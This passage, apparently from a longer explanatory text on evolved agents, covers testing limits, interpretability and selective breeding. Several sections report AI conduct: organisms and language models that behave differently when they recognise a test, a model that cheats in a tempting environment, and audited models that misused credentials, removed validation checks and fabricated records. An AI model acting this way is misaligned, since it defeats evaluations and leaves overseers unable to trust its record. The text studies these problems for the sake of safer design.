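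If 1% of actual uses had the coin somewhere else and the agent missed it in 41% of those, its failure rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, four times the limit that the 3,000 tests seemed to establish. The same number of tests drawn from actual use would have included about 30 with the coin in an unusual place, and the agent would almost certainly have failed some of them.

In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that repeated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to train agents that could find coins anywhere. The 2023 researchers used a method that let an agent keep learning in the levels with moved coins, without any rewards there, and the agent sought out the coin.

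All these remedies depend on someone realising that the coin's position matters, or on the agent meeting the new levels before its mistakes do serious harm. They also work better in some games than in others. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

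Sometimes the training doesn't settle which behaviour counts as a failure. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of the 102 cases they counted. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so whether this was a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things.

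### Organisms that played dead

In CoinRun, the tests happened to differ from use. Evolution can also create a difference by producing agents that behave differently when tested. Lehman and colleagues describe how this happened to Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida experiments.

Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. As in Avida, his organisms copied themselves faster if they performed certain tasks. They could also evolve robustness, so that mutations did them less harm. He wanted to study robustness separately, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying.

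After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. It eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent and returned the others to the population. Copying speeds should therefore never have risen. They stayed level at first but later started to climb.

Ofria eventually found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them. They looked harmless in the test, went back into the population and copied themselves quickly there. (Two of Lehman and colleagues' co-authors, Ellefsen and Clune, had told a simpler version in 2015, in which the organisms gave wrong answers to the test's logic problems.)

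The organisms did not need to know they were in a test for this to happen. A mutation that happened to stop an organism from copying itself on the test's inputs protected any organism that also carried a mutation for speed. The test eliminated fast organisms without that protection, so the fast organisms that remained were those whose speed it did not detect.

Ofria then drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment, which removed the cue. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because the organisms now performed the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test. If it passed, it could do the task in the normal environment and copy itself faster than its rivals.

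Testing each mutant several times would have made hiding a task harder but would not have prevented it. An organism that does a task half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of hiding it in ten tests. One that does the task 1% of the time has a 90% chance, though it gains less speed. The tests would have favoured organisms that did the task too rarely to be caught, and rare failures are the hardest to find with a limited number of tests.

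Ofria finally succeeded when he stopped relying on a separate test. He tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. He could do this because he could continuously measure the trait he cared about in the normal environment and remove an organism at once. Few designers of agents in the physical world can do both.

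The forager's designer can avoid breeding this kind of evasion by keeping the final tests out of the search. Earlier generations can't adapt to a test that the designer runs only on the winner. If the designer uses the test in every generation to discard candidates, it becomes part of the environment, and agents that pass it for the wrong reason can leave offspring.

### Language models that recognise tests

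Modern language models can often tell a test from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models records of 1,000 interactions from 61 sources and asked them which were tests. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5, and a model that always told them apart would score 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on records of AI agents at work.

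In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, newer tests and more varied records of real use. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three companies' model families they compared. They warn that asking a model directly gives something like an upper limit on what it would detect unprompted. Their records of real use also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

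Another way to measure recognition is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only those mentions would have suggested that the newer model noticed less.

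Reading the network's internal activity might fill this gap. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used that activity to tell test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied. But when Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to recognise tests without mentioning it in its reasoning, none of the inspection methods they tried reliably showed when it had recognised one.

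The evidence on whether recognising a test changes what a model does is more mixed than Ofria's story suggests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six of OpenAI's models behaved in a safety test about respecting warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

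The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was in a test, this had no significant effect, but telling it the right or wrong purpose greatly raised or lowered its success rate. However, they matched tests with real cases only approximately, and their sample was small, with six models from one company.

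At least one newer model may react simply to being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being tested from the effect of knowing the purpose as cleanly as Hsu and Arnesen's does.

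Anthropic also reports an increase for the related model Claude Mythos 5.2. Its investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, because readers need to know the size and direction of the effect to correct the test results for it.

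Recognition affects the failure-rate bound in the same way as the position of the coin, because every test has a feature that actual use lacks. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of 3,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves in the other 600 as it would in use. A clean record then counts as only 600 tests, so the bound is 0.5% and the agent could be failing 50 times a day. If it recognises every test, the record gives no bound. The designer can't make this correction without knowing which tests the agent recognised.

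More realistic tests help, but Infobae reports OpenAI's view that an environment which seemed real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. A model can recognize even a replay of real conversations as a test if the simulated replies from its software tools contain inconsistencies.

### Judging a system from the outside

Because of these limits of testing, Müller and colleagues warn that breeding can go wrong even under human control, since people will have to judge complex evolved systems by what they do. If the tests miss a rare catastrophic failure, people could keep breeding from a system that has it because it scores very well. Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse.

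They give no figures for this argument, but some follow from the calculations above. If an agent fails catastrophically in one use in a million, 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of revealing the fault. At 10,000 uses a day, the agent will fail this way about once every hundred days. Selection can't remove the fault either, because nearly all candidates with it will score as well as they would without it. This part of the argument holds even if their critic Boudry is right that AI systems are still far from evolving out of human control.

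The same arithmetic applies to a hand-written program that people test only from the outside. But the designer of an evolved agent usually has less besides test results to help predict what it will do in untested cases, because nobody wrote its rules for reasons that would also apply to those cases.

Müller and colleagues' conclusion is too strong, however, if it means outward tests can never find a rare failure. Random tests are an inefficient way to find one, but testers can look for failures deliberately. A tester who thought of moving the coin would have exposed the CoinRun agents' failure within a few levels. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes "adversarial auditing" alongside fixed tests and monitoring. In these audits, Infobae explains, AI agents with a lot of computing power search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents caught models using other people's credentials,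 removing validation checks that were in their way and fabricating records.

An audit that finds a failure gives the designer something to fix, but one that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The auditors did not draw their test situations from actual use, so the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply. A clean result is only as reassuring as the auditors' record of finding faults that other people deliberately planted for them to find.

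### Agents that need fewer tests

If an evolved agent has few possible inputs, the designer can try all of them and find even the rarest failure, so the argument from outward behaviour does not apply to it. The forager has 1,024 sensor patterns, and a computer can check its action in every one almost instantly. Each extra on/off sensor doubles the number of checks. At a million checks per second, 40 sensors would take about 13 days and 60 would take over 36,000 years. Each bit of memory also doubles the number, so an agent with 40 sensors and 20 bits of memory would take as long to check as one with 60 sensors and no memory. An agent that receives camera images or written language has too many possible inputs to check them all.

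A designer can prove some limits on what even a large agent will do. Suppose a small hand-written guard sits between an evolved agent and its motors, and replaces "step forward" with "stay put" whenever the thorns-ahead sensor is on. Even if the agent is a neural network with a billion parameters that nobody understands, it will not step into thorns as long as the sensor works and the agent can't alter the guard. The designer can then spend the testing time on the sensor, which is simpler than the agent but has its own failure rate.

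A guard of this kind can enforce "never step forward when this sensor is on" but not "never mislead a customer", because the limit has to be stated in terms of what the guard can detect. The guard may also cause new failures, such as leaving a forager standing forever in front of a thorn bush, so the designer has to test the agent and guard together for everything the proof doesn't cover.

Some evolved agents are programs that a person can read. A designer may have tested an agent only on levels with the coin at the end. If they can see from its program that it compares the coin's position with its own and moves towards the coin, they have good reason to expect it to find a coin in the middle of a level too.

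## Reading the evolved program or network

A designer who can read the winning program or network may settle questions that testing leaves open, but a score that measures only behaviour does not reward readability. Some evolved designs, the best known being a small electronic circuit, have been hard to understand even after months of study by the people who evolved them.

### Thompson's tone circuit

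*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search that scored every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells that a computer can turn into different circuits by loading settings into its memory. Each cell can perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and the genome was the 1,800 bits that set what those cells did and how they were connected.

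The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task could not be done this way. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

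In each generation of 50, Thompson's program copied the best genome unchanged from the previous generation and bred the other 49, with 2.7 mutated bits each on average. It scored a circuit by playing five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and comparing the average output voltages. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output counted as high or low, had failed. Thompson thought the score had to reward very small improvements.

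At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one roughly copied its input to its output. The output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every connection that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half the cells. Next, a program picked cells at random and held each at a constant value, keeping the change if the score did not drop. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

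Some of those cells had no connected path to the output. One cell's result was not routed anywhere, yet holding it constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and on the particular piece of silicon it ran on. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage for a small part of the time. When he loaded the circuit into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same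 model.

An ordinary digital circuit would pass all these tests, because its designer follows rules that make the details of the chip irrelevant. The cells are made of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously, and the rules require each voltage to settle at "on" or "off" before anything depends on it. Thompson imposed no such rules, so any physical property of that piece of silicon could contribute to the score.

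### What the analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later spent months analysing the circuit. They began by drawing its diagram as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. The diagram had three parts, all containing loops through which a gate's output could affect its own input.

According to the diagram, the first two parts of the circuit should stop changing within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stay still until it went low again, while the third part just held the output steady. Measurements agreed, and the chip's power consumption fell to its resting level. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a high pulse, the output was correct for the pulse's length. The circuit could distinguish a 50-microsecond pulse from a 500-microsecond one, although it seemed inactive during both.

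The researchers suspected that very short signals might be circulating unnoticed, so they built a detector on the chip, but it detected none. They also simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate small chips, but neither version could tell the tones apart.

The records of the search were more helpful. The first ancestor that responded to frequency at all behaved more simply. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. The final circuit does something similar internally. When a pulse ends, the circuit's first part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two parts turn the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie beside or along these signals' route and slightly change the delays.

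Thompson and Layzell explained nearly everything about how the chip worked except how it stored the length of the pulse. They guessed that something in the chip slowly charged or discharged while the input was high, but they could not confirm this.

### Evolving circuits for more than one chip

In 1996 Thompson proposed making the circuit less dependent on its chip by scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried a version of this. He listed the conditions that affected the circuit, including temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and position on the chip, and then let the old population continue evolving on five chips held at the extremes of those conditions. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

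In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) also gave the search a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used it. This time an ordinary digital simulation behaved exactly like the real circuit, so the logic diagram contained everything that mattered to the circuit's behavior.

Thompson and Layzell selected for robustness and got a circuit that was also easier to analyse. A circuit that has to work on several chips can't depend much on the quirks of any one of them, so an explanation has fewer physical details to account for. But the simulation still showed many brief signals that a human designer would have avoided, and Thompson suggested that evolution can find digital circuits outside the range that people normally design.

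### Why evolved designs are hard to read

Human designers cannot keep track of every interaction in a system at once, so they divide it into parts that they can understand separately and limit how the parts affect one another. A search that only scores complete candidates can work without these divisions. Nothing in Thompson's representation favoured separate modules, and he was not surprised to find none. The question of what each part is for may then have no answer, even if the whole system works well.

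Evolved designs also contain many parts that do nothing. In the tone circuit, 68 of the 100 cells could be held constant without harm, and most rows of the forager's table never affected its score. A reader has to identify these parts, and a part that did nothing during the search may still do something in a new situation.

The parts that do matter often have several uses. In Lenski and colleagues' populations, most of the mutations that completed the hardest operation broke an easier one, which suggests that the two had shared instructions. A reader who identifies one use of such an instruction may not look for others.

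Readable designs that work equally well may exist, but the search does not select for readability. Raman and Wagner (2010) studied a space of $10^{45}$ electronic circuits that compute $10^{19}$ logic functions, an average of $10^{26}$ circuits per function. They found that circuits with the same function form large connected networks, so a search can change the design step by step, across most of the space, without changing what it computes. If only a tiny fraction of those circuits are easy to follow, the search is unlikely to stop at one by chance.

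Exploiting the physics of a particular chip is only one reason evolved circuits can be hard to understand. Jon Bird and Layzell evolved oscillator circuits in 2002, and according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), even the circuits that worked as intended often could not be understood when analyzed later.

Koza has defended evolved formulas that work but look ugly. He suggests that people look for short formulas, such as force equals mass times acceleration, because they have faith that the world has an underlying order. People calculating by hand also made fewer mistakes with short formulas, but a computer can evaluate a convoluted one just as reliably.

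That is a good defence of running such a formula, but a weaker defence of relying on it outside the range where somebody has tested it. Suppose an evolved formula includes a stray term $0.001x^3$, and every test had $x$ between 0 and 5. The term never contributed more than 0.125, so it had little effect on selection. At $x = 100$ it contributes 1,000. Someone who can read the formula will foresee this instead of having to find out by using it.

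### Robots built from simple behaviours

One way to get a readable agent is to have the search build it from pieces that already have a meaning. In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (2003), Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag tried this with a simulated two-wheeled robot. The robot scored points for moving forward outside a charging area, but its battery lasted only 285 time steps, so it had to keep returning to charge.

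The usual approach is to evolve a neural network that sets the speeds of the two motors. Godzik and colleagues compared this with networks that chose between commands such as "forward" and "left". They also evolved supervisors, which chose between whole behaviours: avoiding obstacles, following light, stopping and sweeping the area. These behaviours had themselves evolved earlier, some as networks that set motor speeds and some as networks that gave commands. The average results over ten runs were:

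| What the network chose | Average best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Motor speeds | 6,044 | 316 |
| Commands | 5,902 | 122 |
| Behaviours that set motor speeds | 5,845 | 27 |
| Behaviours that gave commands | 6,442 | 28 |

The more readable controllers did worse in two cases and better in one. They did worse partly because the runs were too short. The controller that chose commands was still improving when the runs ended, and it passed 6,200 with 250 more generations.

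The researchers also learned how the best supervisors worked by counting their calls to each behaviour. These supervisors never used area sweeping and hardly ever used light following. The evolved "stop" behaviour was a rapid spin on the spot, which scored well because the robot's centre didn't move. When the robot saw the light that marked the charging area, the supervisor used "stop" to turn it and "avoid obstacles" to drive it there. Light following was slower than obstacle avoidance, and speed was crucial in this task.

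Anyone who relied on the names would have misread this controller. The supervisor was also a neural network, so the counts showed which behaviours it selected, but not fully why.

### Evolved source code

When a language model proposes the changes, the winning program is usually source code with meaningful names and often comments. These make the program easier to understand, although agent 114's misleading comment shows that a reader can't assume the comments are accurate.

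Some of AlphaEvolve's code is very short. Google used AlphaEvolve to evolve a rule for deciding which machine in a data centre should run a new job. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives each machine the score

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and prefers the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines where the job would use processor and memory in balance. This makes sense, because a machine with free memory but no free processor capacity can't run anything.

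Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They chose it over a solution from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret and debug.

A reader can also find a weakness in the rule without running it. For a job that needs almost no processor capacity, $c$ is close to zero and $m/c$ becomes very large. The rule then depends mostly on the ratio between a machine's free memory and its free processor capacity, rather than on how much room the machine has. If $c$ is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero, and the surrounding code has to handle that case.

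Longer programs take more work to read. In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to evolve plain-code controllers for a simulated swimmer with two joints. The swimmer has to reach a target in the turbulent water behind four cylinders, and its controller can only change how the joints move.

The best controller is a program of 244 lines. To see what its parts did, the researchers removed them one at a time. With the full program, the swimmer normally took about 34 time units to reach the target. Without the part that steers by the direction of the target, it missed from all three starting conditions. Without the part that makes it bend more strongly during the half of each stroke that helps the turn, it arrived about 13 time units later. Removing the extra burst for sharp turns delayed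 it by 3.6 time units.

They also trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, starting with networks that imitated the simple program the evolutionary search had started from. Five networks and five evolved programs reached the target in the original setting. The researchers then created 12 new tests by moving the target, rearranging or removing cylinders, and changing the speed of the water. None of the five networks succeeded in any of these tests. The best evolved program succeeded in all 12, and at least three of the five evolved programs succeeded in each.

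The experiment shows that a readable controller need not perform worse on a difficult task. It can't establish that readable code generalises better, because the agents had a library of ideas about how fish swim, which made their searches more reliable, and the researchers trained the networks with only one method. The programs became harder to read as they improved. By the 19th iteration, the best one had 7.3 times as many lines of code as the program it started from.

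### Proving one thing about a design

Despite Rice's theorem, a designer can sometimes prove that an evolved program has a particular property, even without understanding the rest of it.

A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. In 1990 Daniel Hillis evolved networks for sorting 16 numbers. His best used 61 steps, one more than the best known network designed by a person. Sixteen different numbers can come in about 21 trillion orders, but a designer can confirm that a network sorts all of them by checking only the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ lists of 0s and 1s.

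To see why, suppose that a network fails on some list, so that a number $x$ comes out ahead of a smaller number $y$. Now suppose we replace every number that is at least as large as $x$ with a 1, and every other number with a 0. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so we get the same output whether we make the replacements before or after running the network. A 1 therefore comes out ahead of a 0, and the network fails on the list of 0s and 1s too. A network that sorts all 65,536 lists of 0s and 1s must therefore sort every list of 16 numbers, even if nobody can say why its steps are in that order.

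Thompson and Layzell made a less complete argument of this kind about the tone circuit. They worried that it might work for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, as some simple electronic systems do. The search could not have selected against this, because it tested each circuit for only five seconds.

Their argument uses the fact that one input can settle the output of some logic gates. If one input of an AND gate is 0, for instance, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. In the tone circuit, a high input settles one gate after another until it has broken every loop in the first two parts. Those parts return to the same logical state in every cycle of the tone, so a fault can't build up in them over hours. The argument assumes that the cells behave like proper logic gates while the input is high, an assumption the measurements supported. Thompson and Layzell concluded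 that long-term faults were very unlikely, even though they still didn't know how the circuit measured time.

### Large neural networks in 2026

In 2026 researchers could read parts of what a large neural network was doing, such as signs that it had classified a prompt as a test, but they could not fully explain any such network. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers had traced how a model adds two-digit numbers, with one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. But their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each account covered a particular prompt rather than the whole network. Inspection could also miss a mechanism that was present, as it did with the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to recognise tests silently. Finding a mechanism in a network is therefore good evidence that it is there, but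 failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is absent.

### When an explanation can replace a test

An explanation can support a forecast about situations unlike any in the tests, such as the job that needs almost no processor capacity. This works because the four terms are the whole rule. If the reader had missed a fifth term, it might have been the one that mattered for unusual jobs.

Removing parts one at a time can miss parts that matter. When Thompson held certain cells in one corner of his circuit constant, the effect of each was too small for his program to detect. Once all of them were constant, the circuit was noticeably worse, and he had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to work out which cells mattered. Backup parts can be missed too, because if either of two parts can do a job, removing one changes nothing, and a reader may wrongly conclude that neither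 matters.

A stricter check is to rebuild the agent from the explanation alone. Thompson and Layzell rebuilt the tone circuit from separate chips, following their logic diagram and imitating its delays. The new circuit couldn't tell the tones apart, so the diagram must have left out something essential. For software, a designer can write a new program from the explanation and compare its actions with the evolved agent's.

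Any disagreement shows that the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Agreement in 3,000 random situations shows only that disagreements are rare in situations of that kind, the same sort of bound that ordinary tests give. To be sure about an unfamiliar situation, the designer has to account for everything in the agent that could affect its action there. That is easy for a four-term formula and laborious for a 244-line program, and in 2026 nobody could do it for a large neural network.

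## Steering a population over many generations

A designer can breed from an agent without being able to fully explain it. A designer starting the forager's search doesn't need to foresee that the agents will walk into thorns. If the designer sees the tenth generation doing this, they can start choosing parents that do it less, and check again later.

A designer can breed a fault out of a population only if somebody notices the fault, the agents differ in how often they commit it, and offspring resemble their parents.

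### The breeder's equation

Breeders forecast the effect of one round of selection with a short formula:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, $S$, is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus that of the whole population. The response, $R$, is the average of the offspring minus that same population average. The heritability, $h^2$, is the fraction of $S$ that the offspring inherit.

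Suppose the foragers step into thorns 40 times on average over the 20 maps, with a standard deviation of 10, and the designer breeds from the 20% that do it least. If the counts follow a normal distribution, those parents average 26 steps, which is 1.4 standard deviations below the population mean, so $S$ is −14. With a heritability of 0.3, $R$ is −4.2, and the next generation averages 35.8 steps.

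The offspring keep only part of the improvement because some parents scored well by getting lucky maps, and they can't pass that luck on. Recombination also splits up table entries that worked well together. If luck accounts for half of the variance, the heritability is at most 0.5, for the same reason that only half of the winner's score was real in the earlier calculation. Scoring each agent on more maps raises the heritability.

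The designer can also measure heritability by selecting for a while and dividing $R$ by $S$. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* did this over ten generations of Arabidopsis, a small plant.

The equation works best for one generation at a time, because selection removes the differences between agents unless mutation supplies new ones. If every forager has the same fault to the same degree, $S$ is zero and the designer has to wait for a mutation. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, warns that the equation depends strongly on the parents' genotypes following a normal distribution. The distribution is far from normal when one agent in 100,000 has found an exploit.

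### Traits that nobody selected

Selecting one trait can change another, which breeders call a correlated response. If thorns grow mostly where there is food, the table entries that lead a forager to food will often lead it into thorns too. The standard formula for the change in an unselected trait $Y$ when the breeder selects on trait $X$ is

$$CR_Y = i\, h_X h_Y\, r\, \sigma_Y$$

Here $i$ is how far the chosen parents differ from the average in $X$, in standard deviations, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$. The genetic correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the same genes affect both traits. Suppose the designer breeds from the best fifth at finding food, both heritabilities are 0.3, $r$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_Y$ is 10 steps into thorns. The average number of steps into thorns then rises by $1.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 2.1$ per generation, although the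 designer did not intend this.

The designer can keep thorns from changing by choosing parents on a combination of the two traits, but progress on food will be slower. If the traits have equal heritabilities and their observed correlation is also $r$, the designer keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the progress. That fraction is 87% when $r$ is 0.5 but only 31% when $r$ is 0.95.

The same theory applies when breeders can't select plants in the places where they will be grown. *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* uses it to estimate how well selection at test sites works for those places. A designer who selects agents in simulation for performance in the real world has the same problem.

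Hen breeding is a well-known case where the choice of what to score made a large difference. Suppose a hen in a cage of twelve lays 20 extra eggs a year by bullying the others, and each of the other eleven lays 10 fewer because of it. A breeder who picks the best layer picks the bully, even though the cage lays 90 fewer eggs a year because of her. Breeding from her daughters will probably reduce egg production further.

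In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) describes scoring whole cages instead. Starting in 1982, he housed each cockerel's offspring together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. In a companion paper, Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) report that the line also became more productive and lost fewer feathers. Muir's unselected comparison hens lived one to a cage, so they don't show how mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. Still, better conditions alone seem unlikely to explain such a large drop.

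Designers can do the same with agents that share an environment. In the earlier foraging game, food was worth 2 points and losing a fight took away 6. Individual selection led a third of the foragers to fight, and they all averaged two thirds of a point per encounter. Without fighting they would average one point, so scoring whole groups would favour peaceful ones. This works best if the members of a group are related, as Muir's hens were. If the designer mixes unrelated agents, a group's score is a poor measure of any one genome.

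Dmitry Belyaev started the more famous farm-fox experiment in the Soviet Union in 1959, breeding from the silver foxes that reacted most calmly to people. In a paper discussed below, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman cite it as evidence that tameness can emerge within 30 generations. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, which many writers took to be correlated responses to selection for tameness.

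In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed the claim about side effects. They pointed out that the founding foxes came from fur-farm stock originally from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and that some of the supposed side effects had appeared there before the experiment began. Lyudmila Trut, who had taken over the experiment from Belyaev, defended it, as did others. The critics did not deny that selection had made the foxes tamer. The dispute gives a designer a reason to keep an unselected population from the same ancestors, because without one it is hard to tell a side effect of selection from a trait the ancestors already had.

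### How much one choice can convey

Selection can specify an agent only at a limited rate. Picking one of $N$ candidates can distinguish between at most $N$ possibilities, so it conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of a million conveys at most about 20 bits. The forager's table has 1,024 entries with four possible actions each, so specifying it takes 2,048 bits, or at least 103 such choices by selection alone.

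To see why, suppose the random seed is fixed, so that only the designer's choices affect the result. After 102 choices among a million candidates there are at most $(10^6)^{102} = 10^{612}$ possible results. There are over $10^{616}$ tables, so nearly all of them are out of reach. (A search that keeps many parents makes many choices in one generation, and recombination can combine their effects. The limit is therefore on choices, not generations.)

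A designer seldom cares about every entry in the table. To keep the forager out of thorns, they only need each of the 512 thorns-ahead rows to contain something other than "step forward", which is true of about one random table in $10^{64}$. With random mutations, ten choices can reach at most $10^{60}$ tables, so the designer will almost certainly need at least 11. They would need none if the representation didn't allow "step forward" in those rows.

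A person selecting agents conveys much less information than a computer that scores a million of them. Picking the best of ten agents conveys about 3.3 bits, and a person would need to make at least 617 such choices to determine the whole table. Deciding whether to release a finished model conveys one bit.

A structured genome relaxes the limit, because one change can then set many rows of the table. The small network from earlier had 44 numbers. If each takes 8 bits, the genome has 352 bits, and 18 choices could be enough to specify it. Structure helps even more if the genome is a program and a language model proposes the edits. A single line such as "if there are thorns ahead, turn left" sets 512 rows, or 1,024 bits of the table. Picking that line from a thousand proposed edits takes only about 10 bits. The rest of the information comes from the programming language and what the model learned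 in training.

This makes steering faster, but only towards behaviour that the model is likely to propose. If all thousand edits share a flaw, the designer can't remove it by choosing among them. Prior knowledge can also speed up changes that the designer doesn't want. Bacteria sometimes gain antibiotic resistance by copying genes from other lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* relays a suggestion by Müller and colleagues that a language model could similarly work out what it needs in order to replicate, then find and add code that does it. The designer's 103 choices would not protect against this.

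### Control and invention

Breeding agents is easiest when the designer knows what they want. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) considers open-ended searches, which are meant to keep inventing things that nobody has specified. Such a search might look for new learning algorithms or, most ambitiously, for general intelligence.

What the experimenter wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. In an ordinary search the reward closely matches the experimenter's aim, but in an open-ended search it is often a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Biological evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, and it still produced human intelligence. But humans pursue food and sex rather than offspring as such, and have invented birth control. A designer who had wanted as many descendants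 as possible would count that as a loss of control.

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that people's ability to pursue ends other than reproduction may have been a good thing, since much of what people value, such as justice or art, comes from it. Most AI safety research tries to keep an agent's aims close to its designer's, but in open-ended search it could be desirable for agents to develop aims beyond the reward that produced them. That seems risky to hope for. The researchers suggest studying how human morality evolved and how likely that was, but nobody knows whether a digital search would produce anything like it.

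Two imaginary societies trying to invent a technology illustrate the tension between control and progress. In one, scientists work on whatever they like and share everything, including better ways of making weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and whom they may tell, and progress suffers. Control could also have hindered progress in Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms. In one lineage, the hardest operation evolved through a mutation that cut fitness by more than half, so a breeder who discarded every organism that did worse than its parent would have lost that operation.

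One compromise is to let the search run freely in simulation, then breed the resulting agents for safety, as people bred wolves into dogs. People could also choose parents during the search, change the rewards or stop a dangerous agent. A model trained to predict their preferences could make most of these decisions. For searches that must never try certain actions, Ecoffet and colleagues propose practice problems, such as finding as many new ways to move as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall.

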